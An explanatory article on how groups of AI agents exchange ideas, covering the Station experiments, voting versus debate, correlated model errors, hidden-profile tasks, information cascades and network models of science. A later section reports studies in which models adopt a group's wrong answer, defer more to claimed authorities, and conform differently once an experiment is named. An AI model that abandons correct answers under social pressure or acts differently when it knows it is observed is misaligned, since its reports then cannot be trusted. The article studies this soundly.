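# How AI agents' exchange of ideas affects what they get right and where effort goes

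## What counts as a good outcome when AI agents exchange ideas?

An AI agent is a system, usually running on a large language model, that takes actions and exchanges messages to complete a task. Developers increasingly run agents in groups that read, criticise and build on one another's output. This practice reflects an old hope about human societies, that open argument and competition weed out mistakes and draw effort towards the work that matters. Whether the hope holds for agents depends partly on how we define success, because a group can do well in one respect and badly in another.

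### Six agents and a research question

Station is a software environment in which agents imitate a scientific community. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used it to test whether agents could rediscover the findings of three recent machine-learning papers without being shown the results. One question was whether a network that had learned to solve a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error forms internal plans.

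Each run started with six agents: three on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They had no internet access and no human help. In each of 300 rounds, every agent received an update from the environment and produced one response. The agents chose their own lines of research, ran experiments, published papers in an internal library, read each other's papers and decided what to pursue next. At the end, another agent merged the findings into a report of about 8,000 words, and a grading agent counted how many of the original paper's main findings, of which there were about ten, appeared in the report with supporting evidence. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a similar exchange between laboratories of agents, which upload papers to a shared server and search it for each other's work.

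A message is anything that passes between agents in such a system, from a short remark to a finished paper. Attention is the limited reading, checking and computing that agents and people can devote to one another's output. Six agents working for 300 rounds produce about 1,800 responses, and every paper an agent reads closely or result it reruns uses some of them. Computation is the processing behind the responses and experiments, which researchers measure in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), processor time or money. Credit is the reward, money or standing that an agent receives for its contribution to a result. If one agent publishes a way of reading the network's plans and another uses it to alter them, somebody may have to decide how much credit each receives for the discovery. Du and Chung scored only the group's report, so they did not have to make that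 decision.

### Better beliefs and better-spent effort

A good outcome can mean that the group ended up with better beliefs, or that it put its effort where effort was most valuable. People often confuse the two.

Epistemic quality here means how accurate, well calibrated and complete a group's beliefs are, and how well the group corrects its errors. Accuracy is the share of the group's claims that are true. Calibration is how closely the group's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a group is well calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent turn out true. Completeness is how fully the group has found and weighed the alternatives. Error correction is how soon the group encounters the evidence against a false claim and stops accepting it.

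These qualities can conflict. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, count both acquiring information and avoiding error among "epistemic goals", but a group that asserts only what it has proved will avoid error and say very little. They set aside the dispute over whether AI systems can hold justified beliefs and examine how the systems affect the knowledge around them. A group's beliefs can similarly be defined as the claims in its reports, with whatever confidence it attaches to them, which requires no theory of machine minds.

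Effort is well spent when moving some of it from one line of work to another would not raise the expected value of the results. An invented example shows how much good use of effort can differ from epistemic quality. Six agents have one day and two questions. Question A is easy and worth 1 point, while question B is hard and worth 10. An agent that spends the day on A has a 0.9 probability of getting it right, compared with 0.3 for B. Attempts succeed or fail independently, and every agent that misses B arrives at the same tempting wrong answer.

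Suppose all six agents take A and then vote. At least four of them are right about 98 per cent of the time, so the group's one claim is almost certainly true. The group also correctly reports that it knows nothing about B. But most of the day's work was wasted, because one agent alone would have been right about A 90 per cent of the time, and the other five added eight percentage points.

Now suppose one agent works on A and five work on B. If the group can recognise a right answer once a member has found it, no other split has a higher expected value, because there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of the five solves B. But if the group settles B by vote, at least three of the five must be right, which happens only 16 per cent of the time. The group will then usually publish a wrong answer to the more important question, even though it put its effort where it was worth most.

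Something like the wasted day happened in Station. On a task about how recurrent neural networks (networks that carry a memory from one step to the next) hold information over time, the agents recovered 41.9 per cent of the original paper's findings, their lowest score. They often worked on maximising a small network's memory performance and paid less attention to how the networks represent time and forget. Agents can make such choices without claiming anything false. Du and Chung relate these choices to the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where searching is easy, and report that agents put considerable effort into directions that human researchers find uninteresting or unpromising.

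The rediscovery score mixes the two questions, since a missing finding may mean that the agents got it wrong or that they never looked for it. The score also uses the human authors' findings as the standard for what was worth finding, so a true and useful result that they missed adds nothing to it. The two questions also overlap on completeness, because nobody can weigh an alternative that no agent has worked on.

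### Discussion, direction and markets

A group of agents needs a way to decide who works on what and whose claims to accept. Under free discussion, agents publish, read and choose for themselves, as they mostly do in Station. Under central direction, a controller chooses for them, as in two systems that Du and Chung compared with Station. AI Scientist-v2, an open-source research system, directs its experiments through one central search. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, a root agent assigns tasks to sub-agents. Under market-like competition, agents bid for tasks or computing time, bet on claims, or compete for prizes, and the prices and payments determine where the work goes or how much weight a claim gets.

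Real systems combine these. Station has a Supervisor agent that requires each agent to submit a research proposal and stick to it for a minimum period, and allows a change of direction only in exceptional cases. The Supervisor does not choose anyone's topic, and it cannot run experiments or publish papers.

### Mill, Holmes, Hayek and Polanyi

The arguments for each arrangement are much older than the agents, and later writers have often made them bolder than they were.

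John Stuart Mill argues in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false assumes that he cannot be mistaken. Mill thought people could correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience", but not by experience alone, because facts usually need interpretation. He gives four grounds for leaving opinion free. The silenced opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain some truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, most people will hold it as a prejudice unless somebody contests it. Its meaning may also fade until it no longer affects how anyone acts.

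Mill thought persecution could defeat the truth. He called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat, and he listed religious movements that persecutors had crushed. He thought truth's advantage was that people keep rediscovering it, until it reappears at a time when it can survive. He also conceded that free discussion often hardens partisans in their views, and expected it to benefit the "disinterested bystander" who hears both sides. If every agent in a group argued a case and none stood back to judge, the group would lack the one party Mill expected to benefit.

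Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared the exchange of ideas to trade in a 1919 dissent, in a case about Russian immigrants who received twenty-year sentences after circulating leaflets against sending American troops to Russia. Holmes wrote that people who realise time has upset many faiths once fought for may come to prefer "free trade in ideas", and that the best test of truth is whether a thought can "get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He called this the theory of the American Constitution, and also an experiment. The argument is now known as the "marketplace of ideas", the term used in the summary in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States*. It holds that open competition among ideas tends to leave the true or better ones standing. Holmes did not explain how competition for acceptance would have this effect or give evidence that it does.

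In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) considered how an economy can use knowledge that nobody possesses in full. If one mind held all the facts, allocating resources would be a matter of logic. But much of the relevant knowledge is local and short-lived, such as where there is an idle machine, a surplus stock or a half-empty ship, and it is lost in the statistics that a central board would have to use. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot and let prices give them the little information they need from elsewhere. In his example, a new use for tin appears or a source of supply fails. Tin users need to know only that tin has become more valuable elsewhere and that they must economise. They use less and turn to substitutes, the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn, and hardly anyone involved learns which of the two causes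 led to these changes.

Hayek did not claim that these adjustments are perfect. He also conceded that a body of suitably chosen experts may well have the best scientific knowledge available, though somebody has to choose the experts. By that reasoning, copies of one model that have read the same files have almost no private knowledge, so a controller that decides for them loses little. Agents that have run different experiments or serve different clients have more private knowledge, like Hayek's shippers and estate agents.

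Mill and Hayek both distrust a single authority, but the mechanisms they describe are nearly opposite. Argument passes reasons on, and Mill wanted people to hear the opposing case from someone who believes it, whereas a price leaves the reasons out. Mill expected discussion to improve people's beliefs, while Hayek expected prices to lead to better use of tin. Someone who uses tin may respond to its price without any view about why tin is scarce, and a debate may convince everybody without changing what they work on. Arguments also use up attention, which prices save. Holmes's image of ideas competing for acceptance blurs this difference, because those ideas have no price, and people who accept a bad one do not necessarily bear the consequences.

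*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) argues that scientists need to see one another's results to keep making progress. Women shelling peas would shell just as many in separate rooms, but scientists kept apart would stop making progress once each had exhausted the problems he could see from what he already knew. Polanyi compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle that several helpers must finish quickly. Dividing the pieces among them fails because few of the pieces in any one lot fit together, and giving each helper a full duplicate set does hardly better than the best single helper. The helpers should instead build one puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever one places a piece, the others can see a next step. Polanyi calls this coordination by mutual adjustment and regards the market as a special case of it. Market prices provide both information and incentives, whereas scientists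 get their information from published results and their motive from professional standards.

Scientists also use those standards to decide what deserves their attention. They spend time on a paper only if it seems plausible, and beyond that they value accuracy, importance, originality and an interesting subject. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, but that part includes the fields next to their own, so scientists' judgments overlap and form a common opinion. Polanyi admitted that this opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time, but he accepted the risk because he thought cranks would otherwise swamp the journals.

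Polanyi argued that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill". He based this on his jigsaw analogy and his picture of how scientists work, not on measurements. In Du and Chung's experiments, rediscovery on the box-pushing task fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent when they removed both the Supervisor and a routine that makes agents periodically reassess their work. So some outside discipline helped, but the Supervisor held agents to topics they had chosen themselves, which is much less control than Polanyi objected to.

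### Yardsticks

The helpers with duplicate puzzles are a useful comparison for any group of agents that talk, because the same computation could have been used to run agents that never communicate.

The lowest baseline is a single agent that answers once and is right with probability p. Majority vote takes n separate attempts and adopts the answer that more than half of them give. If n is odd and the attempts are independent, the vote is right with probability Σₖ₍ₖ﹥ₙ⸝₂₎ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where the sum covers every k greater than n/2 and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Pass@n is the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A group could achieve this if it could always recognise the right answer, for example by using a program that checks proofs. The figures of 16 and 83 per cent for question B were for majority vote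 and pass@5, respectively.

| | Each attempt right with probability 0.6, independently | Each attempt right with probability 0.3, independently | All five attempts always agree, and are right on 60% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote of five | 68% | 16% | 60% |
| At least one of five right | 99% | 83% | 60% |

Voting amplifies the agents' existing tendency to be right or wrong, so it helps when p is above one half and hurts when p is below. However, if wrong answers are scattered widely, the most common answer can still be right when p is below one half. The last column shows the effect of correlated errors, the tendency of agents to be wrong on the same questions. A vote among five agents that always agree is exactly as accurate as one agent's answer. These agents have the same pass rate on a single attempt as the independent agents in the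 first column, so testing one agent from each group would not reveal the difference.

An equal-budget comparison tests the group against independent agents that are allowed the same amount of computation. Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds write fifteen answers, and if each reads the other four agents' answers before the second and third rounds, they also read forty. If the group does better than five independent agents that each answer once, the gain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than the discussion.

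Station outperformed the systems it was compared with, but how much of its lead came from agents reading one another's work is unknown. Across the three tasks, it recovered 62.7 per cent of the withheld findings, against 15.4 per cent for Codex Multiagent-v2 and between 14.4 and 20.6 per cent for AI Scientist-v2, depending on the model. Du and Chung gave every system the same cumulative experiment time, but this does not by itself equalise the tokens agents use for reading and thinking, which they compare separately. None of their four baselines has the same six agents work alone and merges their findings at the end. Station also differs from the other systems in its mixture of models, its organisation and its supervision, so its lead can only be credited to the system as a whole.

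## When do agents that talk do better than the same agents working apart?

Suppose five agents answer a question separately, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84 per cent of the time without the agents exchanging any messages (all five are right 17 per cent of the time, exactly four 36 per cent and exactly three 31 per cent). If the same five instead discuss the question and then answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, the group does better than any one member alone but worse than a majority vote on their first answers.

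*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a lower bound on the probability that the most common answer in a vote is right. Let K be the number of possible answers, N the number of agents, and Δ the gap between an agent's chance of giving the right answer and its chance of giving the most popular wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), which approaches 1 as N grows. So if agents give the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the most popular wrong one 30 per cent of the time, the vote of a large enough group is almost certain to be right, even though most individual answers are wrong. But with four possible answers, the bound applies only above 400 such agents, so it guarantees nothing about a vote of five.

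### Shared mistakes

These calculations assume that agents err independently. If n numerical estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m, so averaging the n correlated estimates is as precise as averaging m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.4, five agents are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones and 100 agents to about 2.5. Adding more agents hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r.

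The formula describes how much an average varies, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on what causes the correlation. In a hypothetical case, every agent shares a misconception about 20 per cent of the questions and always gets them wrong, but is right 87.5 per cent of the time on the rest, independently of the others. Each agent is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but a vote of five is right 79 per cent of the time instead of 84, and adding more agents cannot raise that above 80.

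Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard (12,032 questions) and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard (14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option. On Helm the average was 60 per cent, compared with a third if the models had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

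Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so a group made up of the best model from each of several companies is less diverse than it might appear. Shared mistakes also make models worse at checking each other. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model mark another's answers, the marker tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

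These agreement rates are not values of r, so they can't be used in the formula above. They cover only the questions that both models missed, and the random baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, which they seldom are. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the more accurate ones agreed more, so there is little reason to assume that newer models err more independently.

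Mixing models can still help if some guess too high where others guess too low. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models, from OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta, to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of Amazon products from pictures, without seeing one another's guesses. The median of one answer from each model beat 68 per cent of individual guesses on average. Asking the same model repeatedly, with more randomness in its output, brought no significant benefit. Repetition averages out a model's random scatter but leaves its bias. Different models can have different biases, and for one photograph two guessed too low while the third guessed too high. Three models are a small sample, though, and the method suits numerical estimates especially well because high and low guesses offset each other, whereas two different wrong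 answers to a multiple-choice question do not combine into a right one.

### Why debate adds little to a vote

In a typical debate between agents, each answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. After a few rounds, they vote. Choi and colleagues separated the effect of voting from that of debate by also taking a vote on the agents' initial answers, before any debate. They used five copies of a small open model and seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine and common sense.

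With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent, the best form of debate 73.8 per cent and the vote without debate 76.9 per cent. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 per cent. The vote also took less computation, because it used the answers the agents gave before debating.

Results differed by kind of question. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead came from arithmetic and school mathematics, where it scored 99 and 94 per cent. A two-round debate in which every agent read all the others scored 76 and 89 per cent on the same sets. On the other five sets, the debate averaged about one percentage point more than the vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports a similar pattern among methods for debating agents to settle on an answer. Voting improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2 per cent, while consensus procedures improved results on knowledge tasks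 by 2.8 per cent. Debate may help slightly where agents recall different things, but the gains are too small to rely on.

Choi and colleagues explain the weak effect of debate by modelling an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose the urn holds ten balls, six of them in the colour of the right answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching colour for each. If the other agents are also right 60 per cent of the time, on average three of the five new balls will have the right colour. The urn then holds nine balls of that colour out of fifteen, which is still 60 per cent.

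More generally, if the urn holds A balls, a share p of them right, and the agent sees m answers from agents whose average chance of being right is also p, the expected share of right balls after the update is (Ap + mp)/(A + m), which equals p. The share is then a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A single debate may move an agent towards or away from the truth, but on average its chance of being right does not change.

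In this model, the vote at the end of a debate can be worse than the vote at the start. All the urns receive the same new balls, so they become more alike. Each agent is on average as accurate as before, but their votes are less independent.

The argument assumes that the answers an agent sees are, on average, no better than its own. It also assumes that agents respond only to how many others gave each answer, not to their reasons. This leaves out cases where an agent offers a proof that any reader could check, which would draw the others towards the truth. In the experiments, however, the five agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, so these small models seem to have gained little from one another's reasoning.

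Debate would work much better if agents could tell when they were right. Choi and colleagues tried a version in which an agent kept its answer for the rest of the debate once it got the right one. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50 to 68 per cent, but this version needs the answer key. A practical substitute lets an agent keep its answer if it matches the majority's. Over two rounds, this raised average accuracy across all seven sets from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still slightly below the plain vote.

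Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), reach a related conclusion using a model where each agent infers which underlying idea best explains the responses it has read. Each response multiplies the weight of the idea behind it, so five copies of one argument count as five pieces of evidence. As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes their leading idea approaches zero. Debate becomes less accurate as more agents share a misconception, even if they have no tendency to conform to a majority.

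### Teams on longer tasks

A multiple-choice question gives agents little work to divide, so teams might do better on tasks that take many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. Teams and agents working alone had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps.

The results varied widely with the task. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. On planning tasks based on Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time, while the four kinds of team succeeded between 17 and 35 per cent of the time. On web browsing, agents that discussed the task did 9 per cent better than a single agent, in relative terms, and agents that could not communicate did 35 per cent worse. On software repair, every kind of team did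 slightly worse than one agent.

Records of the runs explain much of this difference. In financial research, a single agent searched the news and company filings one after the other and didn't cover enough, whereas a coordinator could assign parts of the search to several agents at once. To craft an item in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A coordinated team used three agents, but only one did necessary work. Another was assigned to research the recipe, which took a single step to look up, and the third to check the inventory, which all of them could already see.

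Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it accounts for only 37 per cent of the variation in performance, and each configuration in the software and command-line tests had just 20 tasks. The study also estimates extra work from the tokens in the agents' records, and reports it as error amplification of 17.2 times for teams without communication and 4.4 times for teams under a coordinator. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent.

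Kim, Gu and colleagues did not compare their teams with a vote. They joined the isolated agents' outputs without comparing them, which is a much weaker baseline. The study therefore shows that a team can beat one agent that takes the same number of steps, but not that it can beat the same agents voting separately. Larger teams also use more tokens. In the web-development teams of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total kept growing.

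### The equal-budget ladder

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, compare groups with all three baselines, with equal token budgets. If a group writes eight times as many tokens as one independent agent writes on average, they compare it with eight agents working alone. A group reaches level 1 of their "equal-budget ladder" if it is more accurate than a single agent, level 2 if it is also more accurate than the majority vote of the eight agents, and level 3 if it also exceeds their pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight is right. A group reaches a level only if a statistical test confirms its lead there and at every level below.

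No rule for selecting among n independent answers can exceed pass@n, the rate at which at least one of those answers is right. The rule must return one of the n answers, so it fails whenever all of them are wrong. This holds whether the rule counts votes, weighs the agents' confidence or asks another model to judge. A group that exceeds pass@n must therefore have reached right answers that none of its members would have given working apart on the same budget.

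How hard it is for a group that talks to beat pass@n depends on how good its members are alone. If five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently, at least one of them is right 99.8 per cent of the time (pass@5), which leaves almost no room for improvement. But pass@n is at most n times the accuracy of one agent, so eight agents that are each right 5 per cent of the time reach 40 per cent at most. A group that combines what its members know can go far beyond that.

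When every agent could see the whole question, talking did not help. He and colleagues gave GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, to four copies of the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Groups that used a shared message board scored 90.9 per cent, and groups that debated for two rounds scored 89.9 per cent. Neither was reliably better than a single agent, and both were four to five points below pass@n. The researchers also rebuilt three published methods with a smaller Qwen model and tested them on six sets of tasks, including software repair and questions about long documents. None of the three beat the vote on any set. Two scored 36 and 51 points below it on software repair, though part of that gap may be due to agents that never recorded an answer and so contributed nothing to the group's result.

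When a 27-billion-parameter model reviewed the answers of 9-billion-parameter agents and chose among them, it beat the vote by 4 to 13 points on all four sets where the researchers tried it. But a reviewer the same size as the agents clearly beat the vote on only one of the four.

Dividing up the reading can matter more than discussing the answer. In DocSweep, a test built by He and colleagues, each answer depends on several documents in a large collection, and each agent may take only 12 actions. Agents that organised themselves opened many of the same documents and answered 20 per cent of the questions. When three agents each read a different share and a fourth combined their findings, the group answered 93 per cent, 76 points above pass@n. The test includes only questions that one agent with 12 actions mostly fails but that a reader of every relevant document can answer, so the group's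 advantage came from getting round the limit on how much each agent could read.

### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Discussion is most likely to help when no member has all the facts. Suppose four agents must choose a site for a clinic. All of them know that site A is cheap and central. Each also knows one fact that the others don't: site A floods, its lease will soon end, site B has planning permission, and B's owner will lower the price. An agent working alone will probably choose A, but all the facts together favour B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Human groups often choose wrongly in these cases because they talk mostly about what everybody already knows, a pattern that Garold Stasser and William Titus described in 1985.

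HiddenBench is a set of 65 decisions for AI agents. Each decision has three options, and the facts that all the agents share favour a wrong one. He et al. gave these decisions to groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents and varied what the agents could send one another.

| What the agents exchange | Accuracy of the group | pass@n at the same cost | Cost, in independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 70% | 8.6 |
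| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 69% | 70% | 8.8 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split | 84% | 73% | 11.1 |
| Their facts, with comments | 88% | 69% | 7.9 |
| Their facts only | 96% | 65% | 6.2 |

Every group in the table beat the majority vote, which is easy to beat here because agents that each hold a fragment of the evidence mostly vote for the wrong option. Only the groups in the last three rows beat pass@n by a margin that the tests confirmed. The agents that shared only facts were the most accurate in the table and used the fewest resources. Those that exchanged reasons often passed on conclusions drawn from partial evidence, and other agents adopted these conclusions without getting the missing facts. In one case, a comment attached to the facts misled an agent that had all of them. In these tasks, waiting until one agent had every fact helped more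 than discussing the facts earlier, although Mill thought facts need discussion to bring out their meaning.

A single agent with the same budget and all the facts from the start was right 94 per cent of the time. The best exchange of facts therefore brought the group to about the same level. A group adds little if a designer can give all the files to one agent, as Hayek's argument about private knowledge would suggest.

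The tasks also make pooling easier than usual. Most have exactly four private facts, each of which an agent can copy into a message. The software rejected any forwarded line that did not match one of the given facts word for word, so no agent could misreport what it knew. Hayek's shippers and estate agents have no such list of facts, and much of what they know may turn out not to matter.

Training can make agents better at pooling their facts. He and colleagues wrote more tasks of this kind and trained the smaller 9-billion-parameter model on its own opening messages, keeping only those that stated all of an agent's private facts. On new tasks, groups in a three-step debate scored 25 points below pass@n before training and 16 points above it after two rounds of training. In a related experiment with a longer debate, an agent given every fact was 93 per cent accurate both before and after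 the first round of training. Groups with the facts split among their members improved by 18 points on tasks that the members could already solve when fully informed. The agents had become better at telling one another what they knew, but no better at making the decision. The researchers also trained agents by giving each a share of the credit for a group's result.

### Hubs under a reading budget

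It may be impractical for every agent in a group to read everything, so He and colleagues let each of four identical agents read just one message or give that right to another agent. An agent that collected enough of these rights could read every private fact and become a hub, with the others relying on its analysis.

Groups of Qwen3.8-27B agents were right 50 per cent of the time without transfers and 68 per cent with them. One agent became a hub in about a third of the runs. When the agents could also agree on roles before reading, accuracy rose to 82 per cent, close to the 86 per cent of groups in which the researchers appointed the hub. When a cap on reading prevented any agent from becoming the sole hub, the agents passed facts along in relays, and accuracy rose from 57 to 69 per cent.

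Agents used many tokens to organise themselves. Groups that formed hubs without a planning round wrote as much as 21 independent agents, about twice as much as groups with an appointed hub. Where a breakdown is available, about two thirds of the tokens went on negotiating transfers or waiting for others. At these token budgets, pass@n was close to 80 per cent, so even the groups that planned first had no confirmed lead over it. Groups with an appointed hub did exceed pass@n, partly because they were more accurate and partly because they used fewer tokens.

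The rules of the experiment also encouraged hubs. Only an agent that held every private fact could post an analysis, and agents usually could not submit their answers early unless an analysis had arrived. The model described the same hub when it was given only a description of these rules and wrote instructions for its own group. Groups that followed the instructions scored 88 per cent at less than half the cost of groups that organised themselves, though He and colleagues ran the two sets of groups at different times and treat the comparison as descriptive. The hubs are therefore mainly evidence that agents can work out a sensible division of labour from a set of rules, rather than invent one.

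Of the six models that He and colleagues tested, only Qwen3.8-27B formed hubs regularly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b transferred reading rights in 37 per cent of its runs but formed a hub in fewer than 5 per cent, and the other four models formed none. All six are open models, smaller than the strongest commercial systems, and every group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiments do not show whether stronger or mixed groups would organise themselves more efficiently. The ladder's budgets also count only the tokens that agents write, so they understate the computation needed to run a group whose members read a great deal of one another's work.

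## How does who listens to whom change what a group of agents believes?

When a group relies on a hub, as some of He and colleagues' groups did, the hub's mistake can spread to every member. A group can also go wrong without a hub, because its members choose one after another and see what the others chose.

### How a cascade starts

Imagine agents that choose one after another between two answers, X and Y, which seem equally likely at first. Each agent privately runs an independent test that is right 70 per cent of the time, then announces its choice. It sees the earlier choices but not the test results behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

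The first agent follows its test. If the second agent's test agrees with the first choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is balanced, so it follows its own test. Either way, later agents can infer the first two test results from the first two choices. If both agents chose X, the third will choose X whatever its own test indicates, because two results outweigh one. Its choice therefore gives no information about its test, so the fourth agent and every later one are in the same position as the third. A run of agents copying earlier choices and ignoring their own evidence is called an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described the process in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

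The first two tests are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two agents start again. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 per cent, however many agents follow. A thousand agents choosing in turn do about as well as a majority vote of five agents choosing separately, while a majority vote of a thousand agents choosing separately would almost never be wrong.

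Each agent in the cascade reasons correctly from what it can see, but the group loses information because agents announce their choices and not their test results. If they published the results too, later agents could add them up. Similarly, He and colleagues' groups did best when they exchanged only facts. Cascades also damage calibration, because someone who sees a thousand agents choose X might feel certain of it when X is only about 84 per cent likely to be right.

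A simple remedy is to have some agents answer before they see anyone else's choice. If the first ten agents answer privately and later agents see all ten answers, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 16 to about 6 per cent. With twenty private answers, it falls to about 2 per cent. However, the agents answering privately get no help from one another, so each is right only 70 per cent of the time. Private answers also don't correct mistakes that the agents already share.

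### Do language models give in to a majority?

The agents in this example defer only when the evidence favours it, but language models might defer more or less readily. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after the rest of their group had given an obviously wrong answer, and they went along with the group 32 per cent of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports similar tests of twelve models on nine tasks. The six models that could solve at least 70 per cent of the problems on their own conformed 10.4 per cent of the time. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. This is broadly sensible, because other agents' answers are more useful to an agent when its own are unreliable. But it also means that agents are most likely to copy each other on the questions where the group most needs independent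 evidence.

Results vary a good deal with the set-up. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) describes another version of Asch's experiment. Models that always answered correctly on their own often accepted a group's wrong answer, and they conformed more when told the group were scientists or judges than when told they were children or chatbots. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), by contrast, no model conformed at a rate distinguishable from zero until the researchers named the experiment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then conformed much more, but naming the experiment made no difference to two Llama models. Models may therefore behave differently in a famous experiment than they would in ordinary work.

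### When sharing results ends a search too early

A group can go wrong when agents hide their evidence, as they do in a cascade. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) found that a group can also go wrong when everyone shares all their evidence, because shared results affect which experiments the group runs next.

His model is a bandit problem in which scientists choose between a familiar method A, which works half the time, and a new method B, which works slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε. The scientists do not know that B is better, but each has a credence, or degree of belief, that it is. Those with a credence above one half try B, and the rest use A. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes how the scientists then share their results with their neighbours in a network and update their credences by Bayes' rule on the results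 they have seen.

Suppose B works 60 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 60 or 40 per cent. Each success then multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A scientist with a credence of 0.6 that B is better, or odds of 3 to 2, tries B ten times and sees four successes and six failures. The odds fall to 2 to 3 and the credence to 0.4, so the scientist goes back to A. B will do this badly or worse in 17 per cent of sets of ten trials, even though it is the better method. If every scientist's credence falls below one half, nobody tries B again, and the mistake becomes permanent because trials of A provide no evidence about B.

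When everyone sees every result, their beliefs move together, and a string of unlucky results can turn the whole group against B. If the scientists form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, those results spread slowly, so others keep trying B and may find evidence that restores the group's confidence in it. In simulations with ten scientists and ε = 0.001, switching from full sharing to a ring raised the share of runs that settled on B from 89 to 97 per cent. Zollman also found that more reliable communities take longer to reach agreement.

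Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, replied that fewer connections help only in a narrow range of conditions, where the problem is especially hard. With ε = 0.001, a thousand trials of B produce fewer than 500 successes about 46 per cent of the time, so misleading results are almost as common as helpful ones. With ε = 0.1 this practically never happens, and full sharing is just as reliable and faster. Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation" because the people running a real community seldom know whether their problem falls within that range.

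Agents that can run thousands of tests probably fall outside it. Agents that compare compute-heavy training runs, with a few trials each and small differences between methods, may fall within it. Even then, restricting what agents read is an indirect remedy, because it helps only by keeping somebody testing B. A designer can get the same benefit by assigning a few agents to B for a fixed period while everyone reads everything. Station's Supervisor does something similar when it holds agents to their proposals for a minimum time. Delaying publication until each agent has finished several trials would also keep B in use for longer, but it would delay the spread of good results as well as bad ones.

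The best network may also depend on how agents learn. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), which places language-model agents on different networks for a search task, cites Barkoczi and Galesic's finding that the effect of a network's efficiency depends on the agents' strategy for learning from others. Zollman's scientists pool data by Bayes' rule, so language models that follow a majority without weighing its evidence may respond differently to a sparser network.

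### Following the majority in large groups

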